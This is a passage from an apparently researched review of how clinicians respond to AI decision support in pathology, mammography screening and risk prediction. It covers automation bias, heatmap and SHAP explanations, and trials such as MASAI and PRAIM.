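| | No AI, all slides | With AI, model right | With AI, model wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grades 1 and 2 | 91.7% | 98.2% | 65.4% |
| Grade 3 | 76.0% | 94.7% | 31.0% |

The table probably overstates the harm, because the model may have erred on slides that were also hard for people. A fairer comparison uses the same pathologists on the same slides with and without the tool. In the roughly 16% of readings where the model was wrong, the tool cut the odds of a correct diagnosis to about a quarter of what they were without it (odds ratio 0.253, 95% interval 0.126 to 0.507). When the model was right, the tool multiplied the odds by 4.3. For a pathologist with an 80% chance of diagnosing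 a slide correctly alone, that chance would fall to about 50% with wrong advice and rise to about 94% with right advice. Wrong advice did harm at every level of experience, including among specialists in digestive disease.

The heatmaps and probabilities did not prevent this over-reliance, but the experiment can't show whether they reduced it or made it worse, because no group saw the diagnosis without them. The heatmaps may have made it worse, since a map of the tissue most consistent with cholangiocarcinoma will highlight something even if the patient has hepatocellular carcinoma.

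The tool was also a less independent second opinion than it seemed, because it analysed only the patches that the pathologist had chosen. If the pathologist chose the wrong patches, the tool could do little to correct the mistake. Kiani and colleagues suggest that pathologists may have chosen patches carelessly when the diagnosis seemed obvious, which would have made the model less accurate.

It is unclear how far these results apply to hospital work. *Do explainable AI (XAI) methods improve the acceptance of AI*, a 2025 study of prostate cancer grading, notes that very few AI decision-support tools are established in clinical practice. *Artificial Intelligence in Hepatocellular Carcinoma*, a 2026 review, finds that most pathology studies use stored slides and that there is little prospective testing of how users behave.

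### Estimating tumour content

Before some genetic tests, pathologists estimate what share of the cells in a sample are tumour cells. Direct DNA sequencing needs at least 25%. If a pathologist overestimates the share in a sample that is below this level, the test may miss a mutation and doctors may choose the wrong treatment.

In *Stuck on Suggestions*, Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (2026) asked 28 pathology professionals, 25 of them pathologists, to make this estimate for 20 images. They first worked unaided, then repeated the task two weeks later with a real AI model whose output was accurate on about half of the images. The screen showed the model's estimate, its cell detections and prototypes (typical example images). In each round, half of the estimates had a ten-second time limit.

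With AI, the average error fell from 13.6 to 11.7 percentage points when there was no countdown and from 15.3 to 12.2 when there was one. The overall improvement was significant, but the AI round always came last, so practice may explain some of it.

The results at the 25% threshold were less favourable. In 67 of the 560 assisted estimates, participants crossed the threshold to agree with the AI, correcting a mistake in 29 cases and replacing a right answer with a wrong one in 38. The difference of nine could easily be due to chance, but there is no sign that following the AI helped participants place estimates on the correct side of the threshold, which is what matters for the genetic test. Moving an estimate from 70% to 60% when the truth is 55% reduces the average error without affecting that decision, while moving one from 22% to 27% when the truth is 20% could change the patient's treatment.

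Rosbach and colleagues report an automation bias rate of 7%, which is the 38 harmful changes divided by all 560 assisted estimates. Most of those estimates could not have included a harmful change, because the AI was on the right side of the threshold or the participant had started on the wrong side. If, for example, wrong advice followed a correct first answer in 140 estimates, participants gave up the correct answer in 27% of them.

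Some of the 38 changes may also have had nothing to do with the AI. People rarely give the same estimate twice, and no group repeated the task without AI, so we don't know how often answers would have crossed the threshold anyway.

The countdown did not change how often these errors happened, with 19 in each condition. The wrong estimates were off by 27.8 points under time pressure, compared with 19.4 without it, and Rosbach and colleagues conclude that time pressure makes automation bias more severe. But individual errors varied so widely that this gap between two groups of 19 is weak evidence for that conclusion.

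The researchers also measured how far participants moved towards the AI's number, an effect known as anchoring. A standard measure is the weight of advice:

weight = (final estimate − first estimate) / (AI estimate − first estimate)

If a pathologist first says 40%, the AI says 20% and the pathologist settles on 30%, the weight given to the AI's advice is 0.5. Rosbach and colleagues used a version of this measure that ranges from 0 to 1 and found an average of 0.51. The average rose from 0.48 without the countdown to 0.54 with it, a significant difference. More experienced participants relied on the AI less.

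These figures probably overstate the AI's influence. The adapted measure ignores direction, so a pathologist who moved from 40% to 60% when the AI's estimate was 20% would score 0.33 instead of a negative number. In a separate statistical model, the AI's estimate had a weight of 0.44 and the participant's first estimate had a weight of 0.55. But a second estimate made without AI would also tend to resemble the AI's, because both are estimates of the same true value. Giving substantial weight to advice is also sensible if the adviser is about as good as the person being advised. It is more worrying that participants still moved towards the AI's estimate when it was poor, though by less.

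Every assisted participant saw the prototypes and cell detections, so the experiment cannot show whether those explanations helped. Rosbach, Ganz and colleagues (2024), in *Automation Bias in AI-Assisted Medical Decision-Making under Time Pressure in Computational Pathology*, the first report of the same experiment, also warn that the lack of clinical information about the patients may have made participants less careful than in their daily work.

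### What pathologists prefer

Evans and Retzlaff (2022), in *The Explainability Paradox*, studied how pathologists interpret and judge five explanation displays: heatmaps, scores for named concepts, prototypes, counterfactual images and a trust score. The task was measuring Ki-67, a protein in dividing cells that helps indicate how fast a tumour is growing. The study was designed to guide developers towards safer displays, and it describes the choices they face as dilemmas.

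A display that pathologists like can still mislead them. Mittmann, Laiouar-Pedari and colleagues (2025) write in *Pathologist-like explainable AI for interpretable Gleason grading in prostate cancer* that pathologists prefer simple visual explanations that reflect how they think about tissue. An attention map that highlights the tumour can meet that preference whether or not it shows what the model relied on. Mittmann and colleagues also warn of confirmation bias, in which people favour evidence for what they already believe. A pathologist who suspects cancer may take a vague patch of colour as confirmation.

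### Explanations in pathologists' own terms

Mittmann and colleagues built a model that, like the melanoma tool by Chanda and colleagues, names the features behind its grade. Pathologists grade prostate cancer by the arrangement of its glands, from Gleason pattern 3, which looks most like normal tissue, to pattern 5, which looks least like it. The model labels every pixel with a feature such as "individual glands" (pattern 3) or "poorly formed glands" (pattern 4). It then adds up the probabilities of each pattern's features.

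The model might give a pixel a 40% probability of individual glands, which imply pattern 3, 35% of poorly formed glands, 20% of glomeruloid glands and 5% of benign tissue. Poorly formed and glomeruloid glands are both pattern 4 features, so the model would grade the pixel as pattern 4, by 55% to 40%. But a display of the most likely feature would show "individual glands", so even this kind of explanation can contradict the grade beside it.

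The design has an advantage over a heatmap because the pattern follows directly from the named features and a pathologist can dispute a specific claim about the tissue. But it doesn't explain why the model identified poorly formed glands in a particular place.

The training data came from 1,015 small tissue samples annotated by an international team of 54 pathologists, with three marking the features in each sample. The pathologists often disagreed about features even when they agreed on the pattern, so the researchers kept all three opinions instead of taking a majority vote. If two pathologists marked a pixel as one feature and the third chose another, the model learned to assign two-thirds to the first feature and one-third to the second.

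The model matched the annotated patterns slightly better than a model trained on the patterns alone, with an overlap score of 0.713 compared with 0.691, where 1 is perfect, so the explanations did not reduce accuracy. It identified the features less reliably, finding 73.8% of the pixels marked as individual glands but only 44.4% of those marked as poorly formed glands. It never chose the rarest features as its most likely answer. These included comedonecrosis, an area of dead cells inside a gland that matters when pathologists assess risk, so a pathologist who relied on the feature map would not be alerted to it.

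Mittmann and colleagues tested only how well the model agreed with annotations. No pathologist graded a sample with its help, so the study does not show whether the explanations improve diagnosis or help catch wrong grades. Mittmann and colleagues say this approach increases trust and can shorten reading time, but they cite earlier research for both claims. Chanda's melanoma study is a reason for caution, since its explanations increased trust much more clearly than accuracy.

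### Setting aside uncertain slides

A tool can also show the pathologist which answers to doubt. Dolezal, Srisuwananukorn and colleagues (2022), in *Uncertainty-informed deep learning models enable high-confidence predictions for digital histopathology*, did this for two kinds of lung cancer, adenocarcinoma and squamous cell carcinoma. Their software scores each tile 30 times with random parts of the network switched off, and measures the tile's uncertainty by the spread of the scores.

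To decide how much uncertainty is too much, the researchers treated it as a test for mistakes. For each possible threshold they calculated

J = sensitivity + specificity − 1

where sensitivity is the share of wrong predictions above the threshold and specificity is the share of right predictions below it. A threshold that flagged 80% of the wrong predictions and 15% of the right ones would score 0.80 + 0.85 − 1 = 0.65. The software uses the threshold with the highest J. It discards uncertain tiles, averages the uncertainty of the rest and applies a second threshold to the whole slide. Dolezal and colleagues set both thresholds on training data alone, because choosing them after seeing the test results would have made the method look better than it is.

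| Test patients | Accuracy, all predictions | Accuracy, confident predictions | Share of patients with a confident prediction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Several institutions (416 patients) | 85.3% | 97.5% | 66–100% |
| Mayo Clinic (186 patients) | 94.1% | 100% | 70.9–94.6% |

The shares are ranges across models trained on different amounts of data, while the accuracies are for the models trained on the full set. Dolezal and colleagues say roughly a quarter of predictions were set aside. In the larger test, that would leave about 312 patients with a confident prediction, which would be wrong for about eight of them.

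The method was weaker on tumour types it was not designed to classify. The researchers gave it 4,015 slides of cancers that were neither adenocarcinoma nor squamous cell carcinoma, so any diagnosis was wrong. It set aside 78.5% of them and gave a high-confidence wrong diagnosis for the other 862. It also brought no improvement when one cancer was ten times as common as the other in the training data, though the rarer cancer then had only 26 slides.

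For lung cancer, a warning of uncertainty could be useful because the pathologist can respond by ordering extra stains, which guidelines already recommend for separating the two cancers when their appearance is ambiguous. But Dolezal and colleagues did not test whether pathologists would order those stains more appropriately, or whether they would check a slide less carefully once the tool had marked its answer as confident.

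## What does a malignancy score do to the reading of a screening mammogram?

Radiologists who read screening mammograms look mostly at healthy women and have to find the few with breast cancer, whereas pathologists usually examine tissue because a doctor already suspects disease. *Improving Screening Mammography Interpretation* (Gommers, 2026) reports that 874,391 women took part in the Dutch screening programme in 2024. Radiologists recalled 20,002 of them (2.3%) for further tests, which found 6,303 cancers, or about 7 per 1,000 women screened.

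In most European programmes, two radiologists read each mammogram independently and decide whether to recall the woman. If they disagree, a third reader or a consensus meeting may decide. In the Netherlands, about two-thirds of recalls are false alarms, and about 2,200 women a year are diagnosed with breast cancer within two years of a negative result. These interval cancers include fast-growing tumours that nobody could have seen earlier, but according to studies, radiologists missed visible signs of an estimated 14% to 35% of them.

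In many experiments, radiologists assign a BI-RADS category, a standard grade of suspicion. Category 1 means no sign of cancer, 2 a harmless finding, 3 a finding that needs follow-up, 4 a suspicious finding and 5 a highly suspicious one.

### What a high score means

Transpara, a commercial tool, gives suspicious regions a score from 1 to 100. The version in Gommers's latest experiment marks every region that scores 43 or more, and rates the whole examination as low, intermediate or elevated according to its highest region score. An example in Healthcare in Europe's *An additional set of eyes* marks calcium deposits with diamonds and soft-tissue lesions with circles.

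Developers can set the cut-off for a top rating by ranking women in a reference population, so a top rating doesn't mean that a woman probably has cancer. Eisemann, Bunk and colleagues (2025), in *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening*, describe this approach in PRAIM, a study of a tool from the company Vara in the German screening programme. The model gives each examination a score between 0 and 1. The researchers used past German screening data to choose two cut-offs, so that the tool would label about 60% of examinations "normal" and trigger an alert for the most suspicious 1.5%.

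The top group therefore includes 15 of every 1,000 women, but only about 6 in 1,000 had a cancer that screening found, so most women in the top group did not have one. Among the 260,739 women in PRAIM's AI group, 3,959 were in the top group, and doctors found 1,679 cancers in the whole AI group. Even if every one of those cancers had been in the top group, only 42% of the top-rated women would have had one.

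The chance that an alert is right also depends on how common cancer is. Suppose an alert goes off for 60% of women with cancer and 1% of women without it. Among 1,000 women, 6 of whom have cancer, it goes off for about 3.6 women with cancer and 9.9 without, so 27% of alerts are right. If half of the women have cancer, as in many reader studies, 98% of alerts are right.

### Wrong categories

*Automation Bias in Mammography* (Thomas Dratsch and colleagues, 2023) tested how radiologists respond to wrong advice. As *Augmentation or erosion?* describes, 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms, each with a suggested BI-RADS category. They believed the suggestions came from a new AI product, but the system was simulated. Its suggestions were all correct for the first 10 mammograms, to build credibility, and wrong for 12 of the other 40.

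| Radiologists | Correct category when the suggestion was right | Correct category when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Experience made almost no difference to accuracy when the suggestion was right, but a large difference when it was wrong. Even the most experienced group, who averaged more than 15 years in the job according to Inside Precision Medicine, gave the wrong category more often than the right one when the suggestion was wrong.

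As in the liver-cancer study, these falls may overstate the harm if the cases with wrong advice were harder. A wrong category also doesn't always change whether the woman is recalled. In the Dutch programme, categories 4 and 5 lead to a recall and categories 1 and 2 do not, so a radiologist who confuses 4 with 5 still makes the right recall decision.

The same general pattern appeared with older computer-aided detection software, which marked suspicious spots on mammograms. In 2004, Alberdi and colleagues found that radiologists using this software were more likely to miss abnormalities that it did not mark.

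### Explanations and warnings

*The impact of AI suggestions on radiologists' decisions* (Rezazade Mehrizi, Mol and colleagues, 2023) tested whether explanations or advance warnings protect radiologists from wrong categories suggested by AI. Ninety-two radiologists rated both breasts on 15 mammograms, again with simulated advice. Eight of the 30 suggested categories were wrong, six by one step and two by two steps. Radiologists were right 78% of the time when the suggestion was right and 28% of the time when it was wrong.

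The researchers randomly assigned the radiologists to seven groups. One group received only the category, another also received a heatmap, and a third received both plus a bar chart of factors such as the lesion's shape and the patient's age. The other four received all the explanations, and three of those groups first watched a video about the strengths of medical AI, its weaknesses, or both. Diagnostic errors did not differ significantly between groups.

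This is weak evidence that explanations and warnings have no effect, because each group had only about 13 radiologists. The study barely tested the bar chart, since radiologists opened it for more than two seconds in only 9% of cases. They looked at the heatmap in 83% of cases, but a heatmap shows where a finding is. Most of the wrong suggestions were one step too high or too low on a scale of suspicion, so knowing the location may not have helped much. A radiologist had also drawn the heatmaps by hand, so they could not show anything about a real model's reasoning.

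The videos may have been too general. In Vicente and Matute's tissue-sample experiments, people followed the AI's errors less often if they had read how often that particular tool was wrong.

A 2026 study by Filippo Pesapane and colleagues, reported in AuntMinnieEurope's *AI can mislead radiologists*, was much more favourable to heatmaps. Six breast radiologists read 200 mammograms three times: unaided, with AI categories, and with the categories and Grad-CAM heatmaps. The researchers secretly moved 30% of the categories up or down by one step. When radiologists saw the advice before making their own decision, they followed the altered categories in 36.1% of readings without heatmaps and 17.8% with them.

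The heatmap session always came last, so practice could explain part of the improvement. A bigger problem is that the researchers created errors by altering the category, but apparently left the heatmap as the model had produced it. A radiologist could have noticed that the two didn't fit. When a model makes a real mistake, the heatmap comes from the same calculation and may fit the mistake well.

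Showing radiologists how certain the tool is may help them more than showing a heatmap. *Algorithmic transparency and interpretability measures improve radiologists' performance in BI-RADS 4 classification* (2022) found that a heatmap with a certainty rating raised accuracy on suspicious breast lesions by 2.8%, but a heatmap alone did not help. Radiologists found the heatmap unintuitive because it highlighted the rim of the tumour, while they looked at features of the lesion itself.

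### Where readers look

Gommers, Verboom and colleagues recorded the eye movements of 12 radiologists reading 150 mammograms with and without the AI tool Transpara (*Influence of AI Decision Support on Radiologists' Performance and Visual Search*, July 2025). With the tool, radiologists looked directly at 9.5% of the breast area, compared with 11.1% without it, and spent 5.4 seconds looking at the lesion instead of 4.4. Total reading time hardly changed. The area under the ROC curve rose from 0.93 to 0.97 with the tool.

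Gommers and colleagues call this a more efficient search, and it was more efficient for this set of mammograms. But radiologists who spend less time on unmarked tissue could more easily overlook a cancer the tool missed.

Taib, Partridge and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Automation bias in action* with ten readers from the NHS screening programme. The readers judged 60 mammograms unaided and, six weeks later, with a tool by the company Lunit that marked every region scoring 10 or more out of 100. On the 14 cancers the tool missed, the readers' median sensitivity fell from 71% to 39%. Displaying scores does little to prevent this error of omission, because an unmarked region has no score for the reader to question.

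For 14 healthy women whose mammograms the tool wrongly marked, readers' specificity rose from 21% without the tool to 39% with it, so the wrong marks did not lead to more false alarms. AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* describes a normal mammogram that carried three marks with scores of 10% and 35%. Six of the ten readers wanted to recall the woman when reading unaided, but only two did with the tool. The low scores may have reassured them about regions that already looked suspicious, which could explain the rise in specificity.

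Another possible explanation is that readers became less willing to recall anyone in the second session, which would lower sensitivity and raise specificity. The eye movements don't show which explanation is correct. On the cancers that the tool missed, readers made 0.44 fixations per second with AI and 0.47 without. This difference is probably too small to explain the whole fall in sensitivity, so some readers may have looked at the cancer and dismissed it.

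Hiding the marks until the radiologist asked for them did not solve the problem in another 2026 experiment by Gommers, in which nine radiologists read 150 mammograms. Transpara had scored 48 of these wrongly, giving a cancer a low score or a healthy woman a high one. On those 48, the area under the ROC curve was 0.383 without AI, 0.230 when radiologists had to click to see the marks, and 0.213 when the marks appeared at once. A value below 0.5 means that radiologists tended to find healthy women more suspicious than women with cancer, which they did on these mammograms even without AI. On the other 102 mammograms, both displays raised the area from 0.899 to about 0.97.

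Seven of the nine radiologists preferred to see the marks on request. But both displays showed the overall rating (low, intermediate or elevated) immediately, so we can't tell from this experiment whether hiding the rating as well would help.

### Live screening

The Swedish MASAI trial randomly assigned women to standard double reading or to reading with Transpara. In the Transpara group, the tool graded each examination from 1 to 10. One radiologist read examinations graded 1 to 9, and two read those graded 10, according to *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model for screen-reading* (2026). *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening* (2026) reports that radiologists also used the tool as decision support while reading.

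| | MASAI, with AI | MASAI, without | PRAIM, with AI | PRAIM, without |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cancers found per 1,000 women | 6.4 | 5.0 | 6.7 | 5.7 |
| Recalls per 1,000 women | 22 (early results) | 20 (early results) | 37.4 | 38.3 |
| Change in reading workload | −44% | – | Not compared | – |

The later MASAI figures come from *European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening*, a 2026 position paper. If every examination had either one reading or two, the 44% saving in workload implies that roughly 12% had two, or about 120 women per 1,000. Even if all 6.4 cancers per 1,000 were in this group, only about one in 19 of these women had cancer.

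Some cancers found at screening would never have caused symptoms, so finding more cancers is not necessarily a benefit. The rate of interval cancers, which are diagnosed between screening rounds, is a better test because it should fall if screening finds dangerous tumours earlier. In the MASAI trial, this rate was 12% lower with AI-supported reading. The reduction was not statistically significant, but the trial met its aim of showing that AI-supported reading was not appreciably worse. Sensitivity was significantly higher with AI, by 6.7 percentage points, and specificity was 98.5% in both groups.

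PRAIM was larger but did not assign women at random. Radiologists chose for each examination whether to use the AI viewer. The viewer's list of examinations showed which ones the tool had labelled "normal". Radiologists read the rest without AI advice. If a radiologist found nothing suspicious but the tool had rated the examination in its top 1.5%, an alert marked the suspicious region, and the radiologist could change the decision or keep it.

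This alert appeared 2,233 times. Radiologists accepted it 1,077 times, leading to 541 recalls and 204 cancer diagnoses, or about 0.8 per 1,000 women in the AI group. Eisemann and colleagues write that these cancers would otherwise have been missed, which may slightly overstate the effect, because the other radiologist could have flagged some of them anyway. Radiologists rejected the alert 1,156 times, and only follow-up can show how many of those women had cancer.

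The rest of PRAIM's results depend heavily on statistical adjustment. Some radiologists read the "normal" examinations in the AI viewer, then switched to their usual software for the others, so the examinations read with and without AI were not comparable. The researchers, who included staff of Vara, had to change their analysis plan to account for this. Before adjustment, the recall rate was higher with AI (44.5 per 1,000, compared with 38.4). They checked the new method in several ways and got similar results, but a randomised trial would be more convincing.

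More than half of the additional cancers in PRAIM were ductal carcinoma in situ, which is confined to the milk ducts and may never become dangerous. The detection rate for these cancers rose from 0.8 to 1.4 per 1,000. The rate for invasive cancer rose from 4.8 to 5.2, which was not a significant increase. PRAIM has not yet reported interval cancers.

### Why both results can be true

The experiments show that radiologists do worse when the tool is wrong, while the screening studies measure results across all women screened. About a quarter of the suggestions were wrong in the experiments by Dratsch and Rezazade Mehrizi. In live screening, a tool is wrong about a smaller share of the cancers that radiologists would find. In a later Norwegian study, the version of Transpara used in MASAI gave its top grade to 87.1% of screen-detected cancers.

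Suppose that MASAI's radiologists would have found 5.0 cancers per 1,000 women without AI, and that 12.9% of these, or 0.65, fell outside the top grade. In the NHS experiment, detection fell from 71% to 39%, a relative drop of 45%. If AI reduced detection of those 0.65 cancers by the same proportion, radiologists would miss about 0.3 more cancers per 1,000 women. The trial's net gain of 1.4 per 1,000 could therefore combine 1.7 additional cancers found with 0.3 missed, and the loss could not be detected from the net figure alone.

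This calculation combines different tools and countries, and the real loss could be larger. Cancer is so rare in screening that readers may expect to find nothing. Jeremy Wolfe, who studies visual search at Harvard, told Diagnostic Imaging (2025) that misses increase as disease becomes less common. In MASAI, women with lower grades had only one reader, who knew the tool had found little. Gommers notes that the trial gave these examinations only to experienced radiologists, which may have helped. The interval-cancer result is reassuring, because cancers this reader missed would often have appeared before the next screening round.

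PRAIM contains a possible sign of the same problem. Radiologists found 20 cancers among the 154,891 women in the AI group whom the tool had labelled "normal", or 13 per 100,000. In the control group, they found 25 among 107,164 such women, or 23 per 100,000. Less careful reading of "normal" examinations could produce this difference, and radiologists spent a median of 16 seconds on them, compared with 30 on examinations without a label. But the numbers of cancers are small, the comparison is unadjusted, and radiologists recalled these women slightly more often in the AI group.

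Second readers and consensus meetings also catch some errors. For 152,970 women in PRAIM's AI group, only one of the two radiologists used the AI viewer, so the other read the mammograms without seeing its alerts. About half of the alerts that radiologists accepted did not lead to a recall, which suggests that consensus meetings dismissed many false alarms. But a meeting can't catch a cancer that neither reader flagged, and two readers who see the same low score may make the same mistake.

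The order of events in PRAIM also limits the harm. The alert appears only after a radiologist has found nothing suspicious, so it can cause an unnecessary recall but can't prevent a correct one. Participants in Dratsch's experiment didn't have this protection.

What radiologists see on the screen may also contribute little to the benefit in live screening. In ScreenTrustCAD, a Swedish study, two radiologists read each mammogram without seeing the AI's result, and the AI acted as an independent reader that could send a woman's case to a consensus meeting. Gommers reports that one radiologist and the AI together found 4% more cancers than two radiologists, with 4% fewer recalls. MASAI changed the number of readers, their experience and the display at the same time. Neither MASAI nor PRAIM compared the same workflow with and without the marked regions, so their results don't show whether the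 marks helped.

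## Do lists of contributing factors help clinicians judge a risk prediction?

A mark on a mammogram shows the radiologist where to look, but a risk prediction made from a health record has no image to mark, so developers usually explain it with a list of the patient data that raised or lowered the risk. In *Understanding and Predicting Cognitive Improvement of Young Adults*, a study of stroke rehabilitation, clinicians considered such a list critical because they could compare it with their own judgement.

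The model receives a row of numbers for each patient, such as age, blood pressure and recent blood results. Training adjusts the model so that its outputs match past patients' outcomes as closely as possible. One common type, the random forest, contains a hundred or more decision trees. Each tree sorts patients through a series of yes-or-no questions, such as whether the breathing rate is above 24, and the forest averages the trees' predictions. Clinicians could not follow that calculation at the bedside, so separate software produces the explanation by varying the inputs and recording how the output changes.

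### How SHAP divides a risk

The best-known method is SHAP, short for SHapley Additive exPlanations. It takes the difference between the patient's predicted risk and the average risk in a comparison group, and divides that difference among the inputs. It does this with a rule from game theory for dividing a payout among players who earned it together.

In a hypothetical example, a model gives a hospital patient a 35% risk of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, while the average risk is 10%. The display attributes the 25-point difference to four factors: high lactate (a substance that builds up when tissues lack oxygen) adds 12 percentage points, fast breathing adds 9, age adds 6, and normal blood pressure subtracts 2.

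To calculate each factor's contribution, the software starts from the average prediction and adds the patient's data one item at a time. It fills in the remaining items with values from other patients and averages the resulting predictions. An item's effect can depend on when the software adds it. Suppose high lactate alone raises the risk from 10% to 18%, fast breathing alone raises it to 15%, and the two together raise it to 31%. Lactate then adds 8 percentage points if the software adds it first, but 16 if it adds it after fast breathing.

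| Order | Lactate adds | Breathing rate adds |
|---|---|---|
| Lactate first | 18 − 10 = 8 | 31 − 18 = 13 |
| Breathing rate first | 31 − 15 = 16 | 15 − 10 = 5 |
| Average | 12 | 9 |

Age and blood pressure add the same amount in any order in this example, so the table can ignore them. In general, SHAP averages over every possible order of all the inputs:

φᵢ = Σ [|S|! × (n − |S| − 1)! / n!] × [v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S)]

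Here φᵢ is the contribution of input i, n is the number of inputs, and S is a group of |S| inputs that does not include i. The sum covers every such group. v(S) is the average prediction given only the values of the inputs in S, and the fraction is the share of all orderings of the n inputs in which exactly the inputs in S come before i.

Averaging ensures that the bars add up to the difference between the patient's risk and the average risk. A simpler method would remove one input at a time from the full record. It would assign 16 points to lactate and 13 to breathing, and the four bars would total 33 although the risk rose by only 25. But SHAP requires far more calculation. With 40 inputs, each bar is an average over more than 500 billion groups, so software often estimates it from a sample.

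### What the bars do not mean

The +12 for lactate does not mean that lowering lactate would cut the patient's risk by 12 points, because lactate may only be a sign of the illness. A treatment can even appear harmful if doctors give it mainly to the sickest patients, because the model may learn to predict a higher risk for anyone who receives it. *Better Discrimination, Unchanged Practice*, a review of risk models in heart surgery, stresses that such explanations approximate the model, do not describe causes and can be unstable.

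The bars also depend on the comparison group. If the software compared the same patient with people in intensive care, whose average risk might be 30%, the prediction would still be 35%, but the bars would total 5 points instead of 25. The bar for lactate could shrink to zero or turn negative if most of those people had higher lactate.

Inputs that carry the same information share credit for its effect on the prediction. Suppose kidney function adds 8 points to a patient's predicted risk, but the record contains two measures of it. Each measure might be shown as +4, below age at +6, so a short list of top factors could omit kidney function even though it mattered more than age. Filling in values for the two measures separately can also create impossible combinations, with one test showing kidney failure and the other showing healthy kidneys.

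A clear SHAP chart doesn't mean that the prediction is right. If a model predicts a 35% risk for a patient but similar patients really have a 5% risk, SHAP will still divide the mistaken 35% among the contributing factors.

### Wrong advice about antidepressants

*How machine-learning recommendations influence clinician treatment selections* (Jacobs, Pradier and colleagues, 2021) tested whether a list of factors protects clinicians from wrong advice. In the study, 220 clinicians, 195 of them psychiatrists, chose antidepressants for invented patients. Each clinician judged five cases without advice and 12 with simulated advice, which was right in eight and wrong in four. Five specialists had scored 24 drugs for each patient as 1 (best choice), 0.5 (fair) or 0 (worst), and accuracy was the average score of the drugs the clinicians chose.

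The advice came with no explanation, a placebo explanation, a list of factors, or prescribing rules. The placebo was a bare statement that the advice was based on the patient's diagnosis codes. The list gave four items from the patient's history, and the rules included favouring sedating drugs for people with insomnia. Without advice, clinicians scored 0.357.

| Explanation | Accuracy when advice was right | Accuracy when advice was wrong |
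|---|---|---|
| None | 0.394 | 0.298 |
| Placebo | 0.357 | 0.311 |
| List of factors | 0.397 | 0.262 |
| Prescribing rules | 0.390 | 0.327 |

Clinicians who saw wrong advice with a list of factors did significantly worse than they did unaided. To isolate the effect of the list, the fair comparison is with unexplained wrong advice, and accuracy was only 0.036 lower with the list than without it. Judging by the published intervals, the list could have made accuracy anywhere from about 0.10 lower to 0.03 higher. The list evidently did not protect clinicians from wrong advice, but the experiment can't establish that it misled them further.

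Under-reliance was an even larger problem. Clinicians who received correct advice averaged 0.384, hardly more than they scored without advice, although copying it would have earned a score of 1. Across all the cases with advice, they scored 0.356, while the simulated tool would have scored 0.667.

Clinicians who called themselves extremely familiar with machine learning chose the recommended drug 5% of the time, close to the roughly 4% expected from picking one of the 24 drugs at random. Those with no familiarity chose it 34% of the time. Jacobs and colleagues suggest that experience with machine learning models may affect willingness to use them. But the researchers recruited people through social media and gave each a $20 gift card, so some of those who claimed extreme familiarity may have answered carelessly. If so, the experiment understates the effects of both the advice and the explanations.

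These effects did not show up in participants' ratings. Clinicians were about as confident after wrong advice as they were unaided, and they rated the advice equally helpful whichever explanation they saw.

### A score that left out chemotherapy

*Assessing the communication gap between AI models and healthcare professionals* (Wysocki, Davies and colleagues, 2023) tested SHAP bars from CORONET, a working tool that uses a random forest to predict how severe COVID-19 will be in a patient with cancer. CORONET scores severity from 0 to 3 and recommends hospital admission above 1. Twenty-three health professionals decided whether to admit or discharge ten invented patients. For the first five, they saw only the score. For the other five, they also saw SHAP bars and a plot of past patients' scores and outcomes.

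Each set of cases included one patient whom the tool wrongly advised participants to discharge. Fifteen of the 23 participants (65%) followed this advice when it came without an explanation, and 11 (48%) did when it came with one. The explanations may have helped participants reject the wrong advice, but the difference is four people, the two patients had different problems, and everyone saw the cases in the same order.

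Both patients needed admission for reasons connected with recent chemotherapy, but CORONET assesses only the severity of COVID-19. A list of contributing factors can't supply relevant information that the prediction lacks, so even a perfectly accurate SHAP chart would have had no bar for chemotherapy. A clinician might notice the omission, but only by thinking about what is absent from the screen.

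People who agreed with the tool took a median of 38 seconds when the explanation was on the screen and 48 seconds without it. Those who disagreed took 84 seconds with the explanation and 61 without it, but this difference was not statistically significant. Wysocki and colleagues think the quick agreement carries a risk of confirmation bias, while the slow disagreement may be a sign of reduced automation bias. However, practice could explain the quicker decisions.

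Before the test, 20 of the 23 participants wanted to know which factors contributed to a recommendation. After seeing these factors, about a third were more satisfied with the tool and a quarter were less satisfied, but neither satisfaction nor trust changed significantly overall. The explanation did not change how well 57% of participants understood the tool's wrong recommendations, and 17% said they understood them less.

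In *Clinical usability of an explainable AI decision support tool*, twenty physicians predicted whether treatment would control the disease in real patients with lung cancer. Their accuracy rose from 57% to 65% when they saw a model's prediction with SHAP bars. They never saw the prediction without the bars, so the bars may have contributed nothing to the gain.

### When nobody knows the right dose

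Many treatment decisions have no agreed correct answer. Doctors treat sepsis with intravenous fluids and vasopressors, drugs that raise blood pressure, but the best doses for an individual patient are unknown. Experiments on these decisions can measure whether doctors accept an AI's advice, but not whether they were right to accept it.

Two of the studies used a model called the AI Clinician, trained on the records of 17,083 intensive-care patients. It sorts patients into 750 groups by their measurements. For each group, it recommends whichever of 25 combinations of fluid and vasopressor doses it estimates will reduce deaths the most.

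In *Quantifying the impact of AI recommendations with explanations on prescription decision making*, Nagendran, Festor and colleagues (2023) asked 86 intensive-care doctors to prescribe both treatments for patients from these records. For some patients, the doctors saw only the record. For others, they also saw the doses other doctors had given, the doses the AI recommended, or the AI's recommended doses with a list of five factors.

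The AI's advice shifted fluid doses by an average of 90 ml an hour compared with the record alone, and by 85 ml an hour when it listed the contributing factors. The vasopressor dose shifted by the same amount with or without the list. Doctors rated the explanations only about 2 out of 5 for usefulness, and those who rated them higher did not follow the explained advice more closely.

This result is fairly good evidence that the list did not make the advice more persuasive, but weak evidence about SHAP. The five factors were those on which the patient was closest to the group's average. They help explain why the model put the patient in that group, but not why it recommends a particular dose for the group. Some doctors complained that the factors were not physiologically plausible. Doctors took only about four seconds longer per patient with the list than with the AI's doses alone, so they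 may barely have read it.

In *Ignore, Trust, or Negotiate*, Sivaraman, Bukowski and colleagues (2023) had 24 intensive-care clinicians think aloud as they used the same model. Explanations made the clinicians more confident and improved their opinion of the AI's usefulness, but did not appear to change how often they agreed with its recommendations.

Counting agreements doesn't show how clinicians used the recommendations, though. Some ignored every recommendation, some followed at least part of every one, and some accepted or rejected each as a whole. Others negotiated, as Sivaraman and colleagues call it, for example by giving the recommended fluid but delaying the vasopressor. Because the AI Clinician recommends the two doses together, a doctor who follows only one of them gives a treatment that the model did not recommend, with unknown consequences.

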